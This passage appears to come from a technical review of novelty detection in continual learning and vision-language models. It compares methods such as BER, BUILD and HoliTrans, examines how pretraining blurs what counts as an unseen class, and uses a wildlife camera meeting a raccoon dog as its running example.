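ODIN beat softmax in all eight comparisons, so softmax's lead in the earlier study does not hold in general. The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Aljundi and colleagues drew their unseen images from later tasks, dropped misclassified images from the known set, and often used separate heads, where ODIN's scores were hard to compare.

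Methods with higher accuracy were not reliably better at detecting novelty. On ImageNet, WA had an average accuracy of 52.2% and BiC 49.6%, but BiC had a higher AUROC with almost every detector. This does not contradict the theorem linking detection to incremental accuracy, which covers only detection among the learned tasks.

In the runs with iCaRL, AUROC dropped quickly in the first steps and then levelled off, while accuracy kept falling. Miao and colleagues say this is because telling a forgotten picture from an unknown one is easier than remembering its class. The near-50% errors on TinyImageNet make this doubtful for unknown pictures of the same kind. Part of the difference may come from the measures, because an uninformative detector still has an AUROC of 50%, while a classifier guessing among a hundred classes is right 1% of the time.

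### BER: widening old classes and tightening new ones

Bi-directional energy regularization (BER) trains the additional classifier head with two terms added to the usual loss. Both use the energy, which should be low for known images and high for unknown ones.

The new-class term makes artificial unknowns by blending two pictures from different new classes, such as a raccoon dog and a boar if the software learns both at once. It raises the energy of the blends and lowers that of real new-class pictures. This shrinks the region that the new classes occupy, so fewer unseen animals fall inside it.

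The old-class term blends stored pictures of old classes with new-class pictures, treats the blends as old-class pictures and lowers their energy, which widens the regions of the old classes. Miao and colleagues do not use blends of old pictures as artificial unknowns, because stored pictures usually lie near the centre of their class and treating their blends as unknown would shrink the old-class regions even further.

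The signs in the printed equations for the two terms are inconsistent, so this description follows the text. With a blending weight of 0.002, each old-class blend seems to be 99.8% old picture, so it hardly differs from the stored one. The term's benefit may therefore come from the pressure on the energy rather than from the blending.

With iCaRL on CIFAR-100, the energy score alone had an average AUROC of 70.4%. Adding the old-class term raised it to 71.9%, adding the new-class term raised it to 72.6%, and adding both raised it to 74.2%. The gain was largest on pictures of textures (56.2% to 62.6%) and smallest on CIFAR-10 (70.7% to 71.6%), whose objects look much more like those in CIFAR-100. This is discouraging for a camera that has to recognise a new species, which would probably also look like the familiar ones.

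BER had the best AUROC with every learner on both datasets, but it always beat the best existing detector by less than one point. Its false positive rate was between 75% and 79% on CIFAR-100 and about 87% on ImageNet.

### Detection without stored pictures

All four OpenCIL learners keep old pictures, which takes memory and may break privacy rules. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests whether the detector needs them. It starts from MORE, which trains each task's head to reject stored pictures from other tasks. The paper's method, BUILD, removes the stored pictures, trains each head only on its own task, and adds a post-hoc score.

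BUILD keeps some information about old classes, including their average features. Unlike those of Aljundi and colleagues, these averages do not go out of date, because masks protect the adapters of earlier tasks from later updates. COUQ's per-class statistics stay valid for a similar reason.

The table compares the two methods, each with the scoring function that suits it. Both scores include the Mahalanobis distance, which is combined with softmax for MORE and with energy for BUILD. AUROC measures how well the model separates learned classes from those of later tasks.

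| Experiment | MORE: final accuracy | BUILD: final accuracy | MORE: AUROC | BUILD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 90.2% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 70.4% | 73.5% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 69.9% | 69.0% | 80.0% | 78.4% |

BUILD performed about as well as MORE overall, though slightly worse with twenty tasks, and needed about half the training time and a third to a half of the memory. It also depended less on the choice of score: with the energy score alone on ten tasks, its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 4.7% for MORE. The energies from MORE's heads probably have different scales, which softmax hides by comparing logits only within a head.

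Storing one summary per class also works for classes with few examples, at least in principle. *Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each class a centre and a radius. Training pulls a class's own pictures inside the radius and pushes other pictures at least a margin beyond it. The software finds the centre nearest to a new picture and rejects the picture if it lies outside that class's radius. Unlike a single threshold for all classes, this method allows a class with varied pictures to have a larger radius than a uniform one.

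### Features that unseen classes need

A detector can also fail because the network never learned the features that distinguish a new class from the known ones, as in the experiment with cats and dogs. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (Xu and Kao, 2025) tested this with pictures of coloured shapes. One small network was trained to tell blue circles from red rectangles, for which colour is enough. Another was trained on the same two classes plus red circles, so it also had to learn shape.

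They then showed both networks unseen combinations, such as green circles and pink ellipses, and compared the Mahalanobis distances of known and unseen pictures. For every unseen class, the network that had learned both colour and shape separated known from unseen pictures at least as well as the other network, and often better.

Its features also helped with new tasks. Xu and Kao froze each network, trained a new output layer on two further classes and measured accuracy. When colour was enough for the new task, the colour network scored 90.8% and the other 92.7%. When the new task required shape, they scored 70.5% and 87.3%. On a task with pink ellipses, they scored 53.2% and 95.5%, probably because pink ellipses resemble the red circles that only one network had learned. Both scored 68.7% on another task with a new shape.

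Xu and Kao's evidence that richer features reduce forgetting is weaker. They measured how similar each network's features were before and after it learned the new task, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two classes that both networks had learned, neither network's similarity exceeded 0.022, which means the features of both had changed almost completely. In one of the four tasks, the colour network's similarity was slightly higher than the other network's.

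If the result carries over to real photographs, which Xu and Kao leave to future work, the camera's owner could prepare for the raccoon dog before it appears by adding jackals and wolves to the training pictures, even if neither lives in the forest. The software would then have to learn finer features than body size and fur colour.

The choice of frozen network can matter more than the choice of score. In *Open Horizons*, a university class project, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on six classes of CIFAR-10, using features from three pretrained networks, and left the other four classes unseen. With the energy score, AUROC was 64.6% for ResNet-50, 70.6% for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 87.5% for CLIP, a vision-language model. The Mahalanobis score was near chance on the first two networks but reached 87.7% on CLIP. At a threshold that rejects 95% of unseen pictures, the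 energy score accepted 62.4% of known pictures with CLIP and 15.3% with ResNet-50.

The same project compared three simplified methods for learning new classes from one, five or ten examples per class. The best, ConCM, reached 72.2%, 83.2% and 84.7% respectively over all ten classes. But Bhatti and colleagues did not test a novelty detector on a model that was learning new classes.

### HoliTrans and its four scenarios

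Most tests assume that each class is taught once, in a single task. A camera is messier, because foxes return in winter coats and the same raccoon dog may walk past every week before anybody labels it. Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer*, use these two complications to define four scenarios:

| Scenario | Known classes return in later tasks, with changed appearance | Unseen samples return in later tests |
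|---|---|---|
| CINO | no | no |
| CIRO | no | yes |
| KINO | yes | no |
| KIRO | yes | yes |

The wildlife camera is a KIRO problem, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest of the four.

HoliTrans adapts a pretrained transformer to the first task and then freezes it. It multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix and applies a nonlinear function, which tends to make classes easier to separate with flat boundaries. Each class gets a prototype based on its average features. HoliTrans keeps the statistics it needs as running sums, so learning tasks one at a time gives the same totals as processing all the data at once.

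To set a rejection threshold, HoliTrans generates artificial known samples around each prototype and artificial unknown samples around points between pairs of prototypes. If the fox prototype is (2, 0) and the badger prototype is (0, 2), it might place unknown samples around (1, 1). It then searches for the threshold that best separates the known samples from the unknown ones. This helps it reject animals that fall between a fox and a badger, but not necessarily a raccoon dog that lies right next to the foxes.

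Li and colleagues compare HoliTrans with 22 baselines. Twenty of them pair each of five continual learners with each of four novelty scores, and the other two, MORE and Pro-KT, were built for open-world continual learning. In CIRO, the known and unseen classes both came from CIFAR-100. In KIRO, 25 known and 25 unseen classes came from CORe50, a collection of objects filmed under changing conditions.

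| Method | CIRO: accuracy | CIRO: AUROC | KIRO: accuracy | KIRO: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twenty combinations (range) | 42–47% | 9–39% | 40–48% | 17–41% |
| MORE | 71.6% | 71.7% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Pro-KT | 77.9% | 74.5% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| HoliTrans | 85.1% | 85.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The figures for the twenty combinations are hard to believe. An AUROC of 9% means that the score almost always ranks the unseen picture as more familiar, so reversing the score would give 91%, which is better than HoliTrans. Li and colleagues don't explain this. It is more likely that the scores were reversed by mistake than that the detectors fail this consistently, so only the comparison with MORE and Pro-KT is informative.

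The algorithm printed in the HoliTrans paper adds the artificial samples to each task's test set and searches for the best threshold on the combined set. If the code does the same, HoliTrans was tested on the same pictures used to choose its threshold. Its false positive rate in KIRO is 9.7% in the paper's main results but 5.4% in a later table.

### Does detecting unknowns affect classifying knowns?

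Li and colleagues conclude that rejecting unseen classes and classifying known ones affect each other. They say this challenges earlier work, including two papers by Kim and colleagues, which they say treated the two as "orthogonal", meaning that neither affects the other.

That is a poor description of what Kim and colleagues argue. They attribute the separation to existing research and set out to overcome it by proving that class-incremental learning depends on detection. They also write that a good class-incremental algorithm "can naturally perform OOD detection in the open world". The misreading may come from their first theorem, which adds the within-task loss to the task loss, but adding two losses does not make them independent.

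Li and colleagues' evidence for an interaction is also indirect. They plotted the class scores of four continual learners in each scenario and found that rejection and classification both got worse as the scenarios became harder. Changing data could damage both without either affecting the other.

OpenCIL gives a more direct test because it varies the detector while accuracy stays fixed. WA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 65.9% with every detector, while its AUROC ranged from 68.5% to 76.8%. A system can therefore get better at rejecting unseen classes without getting better at naming known ones. The results of Aljundi and colleagues more clearly suggest that preserving known classes helps detection, since the methods that best preserved the old classes also kept them easier to tell from unseen ones.

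## When pretraining blurs what counts as unseen

Most of the recent systems described so far, including AnaNC, COUQ and HoliTrans, start from a network that somebody has already trained on a large general collection of images. The continual learner has had no examples of the test classes, but the pretrained network may have had thousands. "Unseen" can therefore mean three things:

- The class is missing from the label list, so the system has no output for it.
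- The class is missing from the fine-tuning data, the pictures that adapt the network to its own task.
- The class is missing from the pretraining data.

A network trained from scratch on foxes, badgers and deer has never seen a raccoon dog or a wild boar. If the network was pretrained, whether it has already seen them depends on the pretraining data. The standard thousand classes of ImageNet include wild boar but not raccoon dog, while collections of captioned web images almost certainly include both.

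| Animal and software | In the label list | In the fine-tuning data | In the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon dog, software with an "other" folder that contains some | no | yes | depends on the network |
| Wild boar, network pretrained on ImageNet | no | no | yes |
| Raccoon dog, network pretrained on web images | no | no | almost certainly |
| One particular badger that the owner wants to follow | no | no | almost certainly not |

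### When the "unseen" class was in the training data

Researchers sometimes call a class unseen even though their model trained on it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unseen class, and reported an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. Memos were in both the model's training data and the data that defined "familiar" for the detector, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC was 91.1%.

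Such a leak leaves a recognisable pattern. A classifier given the labels separated the memos from the other documents perfectly, but no detector without labels reached 65%. Balachandran looked for this pattern in 24 standard pairs of known and unseen datasets and found it only in CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard for other reasons.

A leak through pretraining usually has the opposite effect. The class stays outside the known set, but the network can gain features that distinguish it from the known classes, which tends to raise the AUROC. Balachandran's check would not detect this kind of leak.

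### How much pretraining leaks

Vaze and colleagues pointed to such a leak in the vision transformer that didn't fit their trend, whose pretraining on ImageNet-21K had covered some of the "unseen" classes. *In or Out?* (2023) tests detectors on classes outside ImageNet's standard thousand, some of which belong to ImageNet-21K, and most detectors did better on those. The two groups contain 9 and 55 classes and differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet-21K were the best detectors even on the classes that ImageNet-21K lacks, so leakage can't explain all of their advantage.

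Seeing a class in pretraining does not guarantee that a network will detect it well as novel. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that the strongest detectors were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Pretraining on captioned web images was often only slightly better than training on the thousand ImageNet classes alone, although web images probably cover more of the test classes.

A more direct test removes the unseen classes from the pretraining data. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) did this with a ResNet-50 and found only a marginal difference on a dataset of office objects. *OpenPatch* (2023) describes a similar test on three-dimensional shapes, in which results fell slightly. In both cases the network also trained on fewer examples, which could account for some of the change.

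Kim and colleagues removed the 389 ImageNet classes that resembled their test classes, and pretraining on the rest still helped the continual learners they tested. One of them, PASS, reached an average accuracy of 68.3%, up from 32.4% without pretraining. Much of the benefit therefore comes from general visual features. The overlapping classes help too, since TPL gained about six points when they were included.

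Individual images can also leak. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found ImageNet test images in the pretraining data of OpenCLIP, an open copy of CLIP. For one of the two kinds of leak it measured, OpenCLIP's accuracy was 14.1 points higher on the leaked images than on the others. Some of that gap may arise because images that circulate widely on the web are easier to recognise.

Researchers take different precautions:

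- Some train from scratch. *Unsupervised Incremental Learning Using Confidence-Based Pseudo-Labels* gives possible overlap as a common reason for this. In its own tests on cars, aircraft and pets, ImageNet pretraining slightly lowered the accuracy of the proposed method.
- Some pretrain without labels. Zhang and colleagues did this for REAL-OW and every detector they compared it with, to avoid early exposure to future classes. They also left out methods that get labels for unknown objects from vision-language models.
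- Some choose test classes outside the pretraining set. Rios and colleagues ran COUQ on frozen networks pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and four of their five test datasets contain no class from ImageNet's standard thousand. CIFAR-100 is the exception.

Even without labels, pretraining can expose a network to images of classes that are later treated as unseen. A network that learns to group similar ImageNet images may well separate boars from deer without receiving the label "boar".

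The effect is hard to spot in results. Switching VB-CGCD to DINOv2, a newer network pretrained without labels, raised final accuracy by 2.4 to 4.0 points on three datasets but left it at 87.3% on ImageNet-100. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* suggests that pretraining had already made full use of this dataset. But TinyImageNet, which also consists of ImageNet classes, was one of the three that improved.

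### Detecting unknowns by name

Vision-language models such as CLIP make leakage harder to avoid because they learn names along with pictures. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder turn pictures and text into feature vectors of the same length. Training on captioned web images moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

To use CLIP as a classifier, the camera's owner writes a list of names. The text encoder turns each name into a vector, using a sentence such as "This is a fox", and CLIP picks the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. *NegRefine* (2025) describes a detection task in which the system gets only the names of the known classes and no training pictures. The system scores how well a picture matches those names and rejects the picture if the score is below a threshold. One such score is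 the highest softmax probability over the similarities.

Other methods add "negative" names for things outside the known classes and reject a picture if too much probability goes to those names. Suppose a picture of a raccoon dog has the similarities below, which CLIP multiplies by about 100 before applying softmax.

| Name | Similarity | Probability, known names only | Probability with the negative name |
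|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.26 | 98.0% | 1.8% |
| Badger | 0.22 | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 0.20 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Raccoon dog (negative) | 0.30 | not listed | 98.2% |

Given only the known names, CLIP classifies the animal as a fox with near certainty, although its pretraining data almost certainly included raccoon dogs. Adding the negative name corrects this, but one that doesn't match, such as "tractor" with a similarity of 0.12, would leave the fox's probability at 98.0%.

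Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured how often such models make this mistake. They showed six models each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without the correct name. Every answer in the second round was therefore wrong, and the model should have rejected it. CLIP's highest softmax probability separated its correct answers from these errors with an AUROC of 79.7%, and the best model reached 85.4%. When the threshold kept 95% of the correct answers, only about half of the accepted answers were correct.

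The test is hard because ImageNet has many similar classes, and removing one dog breed leaves over a hundred others. Some answers counted as errors may also be reasonable, because many ImageNet pictures show objects of several classes. But a camera that must tell raccoon dogs from foxes also has to separate similar classes.

*COOkeD* (2025) reports that CLIP without further training is generally better at detecting unseen classes that are very different from the known ones than those that are similar. Similar classes are even harder for it to detect in kinds of images that its pretraining covered poorly, such as textures. On textures, it did very poorly, and a small ResNet-18 trained on them did much better. Infrared images of forest animals might be a similar case.

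### Is this still open-set recognition?

Open-set recognition allows no side-information about unseen classes, and a class name is side-information once a network can turn it into features. Whether a method counts as open-set recognition therefore depends on which class names it uses.

If the label list contains only fox, badger and deer, the system has no label for raccoon dogs, and the task is open-set recognition as far as the list goes. If the owner adds "raccoon dog" because one might turn up, the task becomes zero-shot learning, even if the system reports the animal only as "unknown".

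A long general list of negative names is harder to classify. If the list is every noun in a dictionary, it includes "raccoon dog" even though nobody foresaw that class, so the system has side-information that nobody chose to give it.

The choice of names has a large effect. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested SigLIP2-g, most of the errors disappeared only with the true names of the unseen classes. A deployed system would have those names only if its list happened to contain them.

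Miller and colleagues propose redefining an open-set situation as one where a class in the picture is missing from the list of names the model compares with it. This makes the problem easy to test but drops the idea of novelty, since a class the model recognises well counts as unknown whenever it is not on the list. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* describes a related problem. Methods trained on phrases such as "no dog" may recognise the test classes from pretraining instead of inferring that they are unfamiliar.

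### The case that pretraining removes the problem

There is a good argument that pretraining removes most of the problem for the raccoon dog. A web-trained network already has features for the animal and associates its name with its appearance. The owner could list every mammal in Europe, and because adding a name changes no weights, the software would forget nothing. There would be no need to discover the class or label forty pictures of it.

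This argument has a weakness, because Miller and colleagues found that simply adding more names made both classification and the rejection of unknown objects worse. Each new name is another chance for a wrong match, so an ordinary fox might now be labeled a corsac fox. A list of everything a camera might record would be much longer than a list of European mammals.

The argument also assumes that the model has connected the picture to the name. Many multimodal language models join a pretrained image network to a pretrained language model through a small trained component called an adapter. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports a test that left certain concepts, such as zebras, out of the adapter's training data. The image network and the language model had each learned these concepts, but the combined model detected them in only 3.8%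 of cases. A class can therefore appear in the pretraining data of both networks and still be unseen by the combined model.

### Rare and new concepts

The opposing view is that pretraining has moved the problem to rare, new or private concepts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training*, tested this with 674 classes whose names never occur in LAION-400M, the 400 million captioned images used to train some OpenCLIP models. For comparison, they chose 324 classes whose names do occur in it, from the same nine domains, such as insects, food and landmarks.

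OpenCLIP's image features grouped the absent classes almost as well as the others, with clustering accuracies of 63.1% and 68.2%. But its accuracy at matching pictures to names was far lower on the absent classes. A system like this could group pictures of an unfamiliar animal without being able to name it, which is enough for category discovery. Chen and colleagues therefore keep both encoders fixed and train only the vectors for the new names, using a few captioned examples.

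They conclude that larger collections offer no promise of fixing the mismatch. Their evidence is mixed, because OpenCLIP did better on the classes still absent from LAION-5B, which is more than ten times larger, than on the classes with known names. The absent classes may be easier. A missing name also doesn't prove that the pictures are missing, since LAION could contain them under other captions.

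*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 CLIP-type models on 560 phrases, including concepts affected by change over time, fictional things and concepts specific to a culture. A model recognises a concept if the similarity between picture and phrase exceeds a threshold that only about 5% of ordinary pictures exceed for any phrase. On the full set of 30,752 pictures, recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. Average recognition was 61.6% for models from 2021, 74.6% for those from 2024 and 72.5% for those from 2025, so newer models were not reliably better.

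On a harder subset, the average rose from 22.8% in 2021 to 52.4% in 2025, but this overstates the progress. Luo and colleagues built the subset from pictures that a 2021 CLIP model matched poorly to the accompanying phrases. That model is one of the five in the 2021 group, all of which are CLIP models.

*Concept-pedia* gives similar evidence for ordinary but less common concepts. A large CLIP model scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 42.3% on a set of almost ten thousand concepts. The larger number of concepts may account for part of the drop.

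### Multimodal language models and private concepts

Multimodal language models can name an object without choosing from a list of classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compared answers given with and without a list on ImageNet pictures. LLaVA-OV scored 62.0% when it answered freely and software matched its answer to the nearest class, but 43.4% when it had to choose from the class list. InternVL3.5 did better with the list, scoring 64.1% against 59.2%. The experiment used known classes, so it doesn't show whether the models would label an unfamiliar object as unfamiliar.

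*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) comes closer to that question by using 90 newly constructed visual concepts that no model could have met in pretraining. Each concept has up to twenty versions that depart increasingly from the original. The study tested five models on them and collected 2,400 human judgments for comparison. The models had trouble learning a concept from the conversation when it contradicted what they had learned in pretraining, and they applied the new names to altered versions that people rejected. This is the same kind of error as calling a raccoon dog a fox, except that the model has only just learned the name.

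Private concepts can't be in the pretraining data either, unless somebody has published them. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant that should recognise its user's own dog or cup without the user registering it first. The assistant can already identify dogs in general, but it has to decide whether a particular dog is one it has seen before. It mixes up two dogs' histories if it mistakes a new dog for the old one, and splits one dog's history in two if it mistakes the old dog for a new one.

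TAME-O stores descriptions and pictures of each concept in order and compares a new picture with them. Recent memories count more because a concept's appearance can change, as when a dog grows or a cup gets chipped. A memory's weight is exp(−λ · age / N), where age is the number of updates since it was stored, N is the number of memories for that concept, and λ sets how quickly the weight falls with age. Suppose a puppy has four memories whose similarities to a new picture are 0.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.5, oldest first. Similarity can reach 2 because the system adds the scores for text and picture. The plain average is 1.2, but with λ = 2 the weighted average is 1.34, so the grown dog has a better chance of matching its own record.

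The language model then receives the best-matching concepts and the recent conversation, and classifies the dog as one of those concepts or as new. At regular intervals, TAME-O also compares its stored concepts and checks whether to merge the most similar pairs, which can repair a split history. The language model makes the final decision without a fixed threshold, so its tendency to apply new names too broadly could lead it to treat two similar dogs as one.
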